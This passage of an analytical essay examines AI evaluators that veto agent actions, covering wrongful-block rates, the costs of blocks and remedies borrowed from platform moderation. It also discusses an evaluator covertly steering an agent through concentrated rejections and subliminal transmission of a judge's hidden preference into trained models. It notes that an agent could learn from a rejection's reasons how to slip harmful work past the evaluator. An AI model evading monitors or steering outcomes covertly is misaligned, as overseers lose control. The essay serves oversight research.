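The effect compounds when an agent makes many choices. If the evaluator rejects 0.4% of the agent's choices at every step, then over 200 steps it can make any particular sequence of actions at most (1 / 0.996)²⁰⁰, or about 2.2, times as likely. If the agent would otherwise take a particular harmful route in one task out of a million, the evaluator could raise that to about two in a million.

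However, this limit doesn't hold if the evaluator concentrates its rejections in a few tasks. With an average rejection rate of 0.4%, it could reject almost everything in one task out of 250, and an operator who watched only the average wouldn't notice. The evaluator also has more influence if it explains its rejections. When it rejects a design and recommends a particular software library, it helps write the program, whereas a rejection without an explanation leaves the agent to choose what to try next.

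Rejections can also influence a model if developers later train it on the evaluator's choices. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026), Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues had a small language model, the student, write five continuations for each of many number sequences. A second copy of the model, told to love a particular animal, acted as judge. The researchers measured how much more probable each continuation became under those instructions, then trained the student to prefer the highest-scoring continuation and avoid the lowest.

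The student saw only numbers, but it tended to acquire the judge's animal preference. It leaned more towards the judge's animal than a student trained on the same labels reversed on 96% of test questions for lions and 82% for cats, but only 52% for pandas, which is about chance. When the judge instead gave its choice in text, as most evaluators do, a bias that came only from its instructions did not carry over to the student for any of the three animals.

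In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali and colleagues (2026) came closer to a veto because they only selected which examples to keep from an existing dataset. The examples they kept appeared unrelated to the intended trait, but a model trained on them acquired it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirms that such a selection strengthens the trait more than a random subset does, and notes that the effect can carry over to a different model. In both experiments, the researchers selected examples deliberately and used a model's internal probabilities. So the results show that selecting examples can steer a model, but not that an ordinary evaluator is likely to do this.

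*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that a misaligned judge is much less dangerous than a misaligned agent because it only evaluates outputs and so has few ways to affect the world. The key remaining risk it names is that the judge will deliberately fail to flag bad behaviour. On this argument, steering should be a minor concern. The calculation above supports this view when rejections are rare and evenly spread, but it is less reassuring when the evaluator gives detailed feedback over a long run, or when developers train on the work it lets through.

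Testing the evaluator on old cases may not reveal steering. *Friend or Foe* (2025) uses an economic model to study how much discretion to give an AI whose alignment is unknown, and finds that checking the AI's predictions against established data doesn't prevent a misaligned AI from making harmful recommendations. Similarly, an evaluator could give the right verdict in every test with a known answer and still favour one kind of work where the answer is open. Operators should also compare the good work it rejects with the good work it releases. A systematic difference would be evidence of steering, though not of intent.

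### What a block costs an agent

Content filters and AI vetoes differ most in what happens after a rejection. A video blocked in its first few days may permanently lose most of its audience, whereas an agent can revise a blocked command within seconds. The evaluator can also give the agent a reason for the rejection, and for some work, such as code, an automatic test can check whether the revision works.

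These advantages have limits. A retry helps only if the new attempt lacks whatever triggered the mistaken veto. That is more likely if the evaluator explains its decision, but the agent also learns from the explanation how to get harmful work past the evaluator. An automatic test can show that a program sorts a list correctly, but not whether the user wanted the old list deleted.

Some actions need no veto because people can undo them. Auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project without a classifier check, since version control keeps the earlier versions and the user can review the changes. People can't undo sending an email or giving someone instructions for growing a pathogen.

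Even rare mistakes add up over a long task. If each harmless action has an independent chance f of a wrongful block, the chance of at least one in n actions is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

At auto mode's measured wrongful-block rate of 0.4%, the chance of at least one wrongful block over 200 actions is 55%. The first stage alone has a rate of 8.5%, which gives an 83% chance over just 20 actions.

How much this matters depends on what a block does. Suppose that a task has 200 actions of one minute each, that a retry takes one minute and always succeeds, and that a person takes ten minutes to review a block and lift it:

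| Result of a wrongful block | At 0.4% | At 8.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | 0.8 minutes added on average | 17 minutes added |
| Human review | 8 minutes added | 170 minutes added |
| Task abandoned | 55% of tasks lost | All but about one in 52 million lost |

The evaluator is equally accurate in all three rows, so an error rate alone says little about how much work an operator will lose.

The threshold should also depend on how much time a wrongful block wastes. Suppose that a missed dangerous action does as much harm as losing 1,000 minutes of work. To minimize expected harm, the evaluator should block when the probability of danger exceeds 0.1% if a wrongful block leads to a one-minute retry, 1% if it leads to a ten-minute review, and 9% if it destroys 100 minutes of work. Unattended tasks are harder to judge, because a block is more likely to end the task, but damage may also go unnoticed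 for longer.

Wrongful blocks will often come in groups, because agents tend to retry with something similar. If they always came in groups of four, a 0.4% rate of wrongful blocks would still average 0.8 per task, but only about 18% of tasks would have any. Each of those tasks would stop under auto mode's limit of three blocks in a row. Grouping therefore reduces the number of tasks affected but makes each failure more serious.

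### What each remedy would catch

Operators have to decide which mistakes they prefer before they can judge a remedy. In March 2020, Facebook banned advertisements for medical masks. Its filters then hampered volunteers who were sewing masks for medical workers, while some scammers' advertisements kept running. Douek argues from this case that critics will always find examples of both kinds of mistake, so it is more useful to ask what error rates are acceptable. She wants platforms to state those rates openly and defend them. An AI operator could do so by setting limits for wrongful blocks and missed harm before it switches the evaluator on.

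The operator can check whether the evaluator is within that budget by re-reviewing a random sample of rejections. It also knows how many actions the evaluator judged, so it can estimate the false positive rate, which outsiders can seldom do for a platform. Suppose an evaluator judges 100,000 actions, nearly all harmless, and blocks 500. If reviewers find that 80 of 100 randomly sampled blocks were mistaken, the evaluator made about 400 wrongful blocks, a false positive rate of about 0.4%. But reviewers who misread the rules the same way the evaluator does will confirm its mistakes.

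Operators can partly measure wrongful removals from records they already have. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, treats successful appeals as a minimum count of wrongful removals, so a low count doesn't show that few removals were wrong. But if a service promises that at most 3% of a set of removals will be wrong and then reverses 4.7% of them on appeal, it has missed its target, regardless of who chose to appeal. Some reversals may reflect goodwill or new evidence, but these would have to make up more than 36% of all reversals for the service to have met its target.

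The same check would work for an AI veto if users can override it, but only an override of the same action on the same facts counts as evidence that the veto was wrong. If an agent revises the action and the retry succeeds, the evaluator may still have been right to reject the original version.

A second stage, like the one in auto mode, corrects hasty mistakes before they do damage. But if both stages read the same material, the second can't correct a mistake caused by missing information.

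A person may be able to supply that information, especially the person who gave the instruction. Other reviewers may help less than expected. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) describes an experiment in which people used AI assistance to report illegal content. When the AI's advice was too broad, over-removal rates were high, even with a form of assistance that reduced overreliance on some other errors. Agarwal and colleagues cite a natural experiment at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which randomly selected 5–10% of its draft decisions for quality review. The review had no appreciable effect on how often cases were sent back on appeal.

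A 2024 article on the legal blog Verfassungsblog argues that requiring a person to look at every complaint under the EU's rules is counterproductive, and that human review should improve the automated system as a whole. *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (Douek, 2022) likewise urges lawmakers to focus on the design decisions that precede any individual case.

For an AI veto, this could mean that when a person overturns a block, an engineer looks for the rule, missing record or gap in training that caused it, and then for other blocks with the same cause. Meta did something similar when it changed Instagram's software to recognise text about breast cancer. Appeals to a person would still be worthwhile when a block ends a long task or delays urgent work. Carozza and Nossel similarly emphasise human contact for severe harm.

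Milder responses make each mistake less harmful. In auto mode, an agent can delegate part of a job to a subagent. If the subagent's actions look suspicious when it reports back, the system attaches a security warning to the results instead of discarding them. Douek gives spam filtering as an example of an imperfect system that people have come to accept. They probably accept it partly because a wrongly filtered message usually waits in a folder where the recipient can find it, and an AI operator could hold doubtful outputs in the same way. But milder responses don't show how often the evaluator is wrong, and they suit only harm that someone can still prevent or undo.

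Forum AI's *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, an essay by a former member of Meta's generative AI team, goes further and treats output filtering as a last resort. It recommends improving the model's training if the filter has a lot to catch. This makes sense for ordinary errors, but a veto also protects against training failures that developers haven't noticed, so they need one even if it is seldom used.

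Reporting error rates separately for each type of work would show concentrations that an average hides, such as Fable 5's blocks on biology. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a measurement pooled across groups gives no bound for any single group. Reviewers need to sample small groups more heavily, because a random sample of 100 blocks will include about one example of a type of work that accounts for 1% of blocks.

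### Predictions that operators could check

An operator could test these lessons against its own logs. The numbers below are rough judgements, and each prediction assumes the operator hasn't already corrected the problem.

1. If developers repeatedly tune an evaluator only on the harm it misses, without changing the underlying model, it will block a growing share of a fixed set of harmless actions. A flat or falling share would count against this.
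2. If users rarely see or contest individual blocks, a random re-review will find at least three times as many wrongful blocks as users had overturned.
3. If an operator measures false positive rates by type of work, at least one common type will have a rate five or more times the average. The deciding fact there will usually be who is asking or what the user authorised. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers already showed a gap of about nine times between chemistry conversations and all traffic.
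4. If an agent can retry after a block, three wrongful blocks in a row will occur at least 100 times as often as they would if the evaluator's mistakes were independent.
5. If an operator runs the same 200-action coding tasks with and without a veto, at a false positive rate of 0.4%, the veto will reduce the completion rate by less than three percentage points when the agent receives reasons and can retry freely. It will reduce it by more than ten points when the first block ends the task.
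6. If an evaluator has a preference unrelated to quality, the good work it rejects will differ from the good work it releases in that respect, and the released work will shift further as the operator allows more attempts. This is the least certain prediction, because the experiments on steering used artificial preferences and the effect was weak or absent when the judge answered in text.
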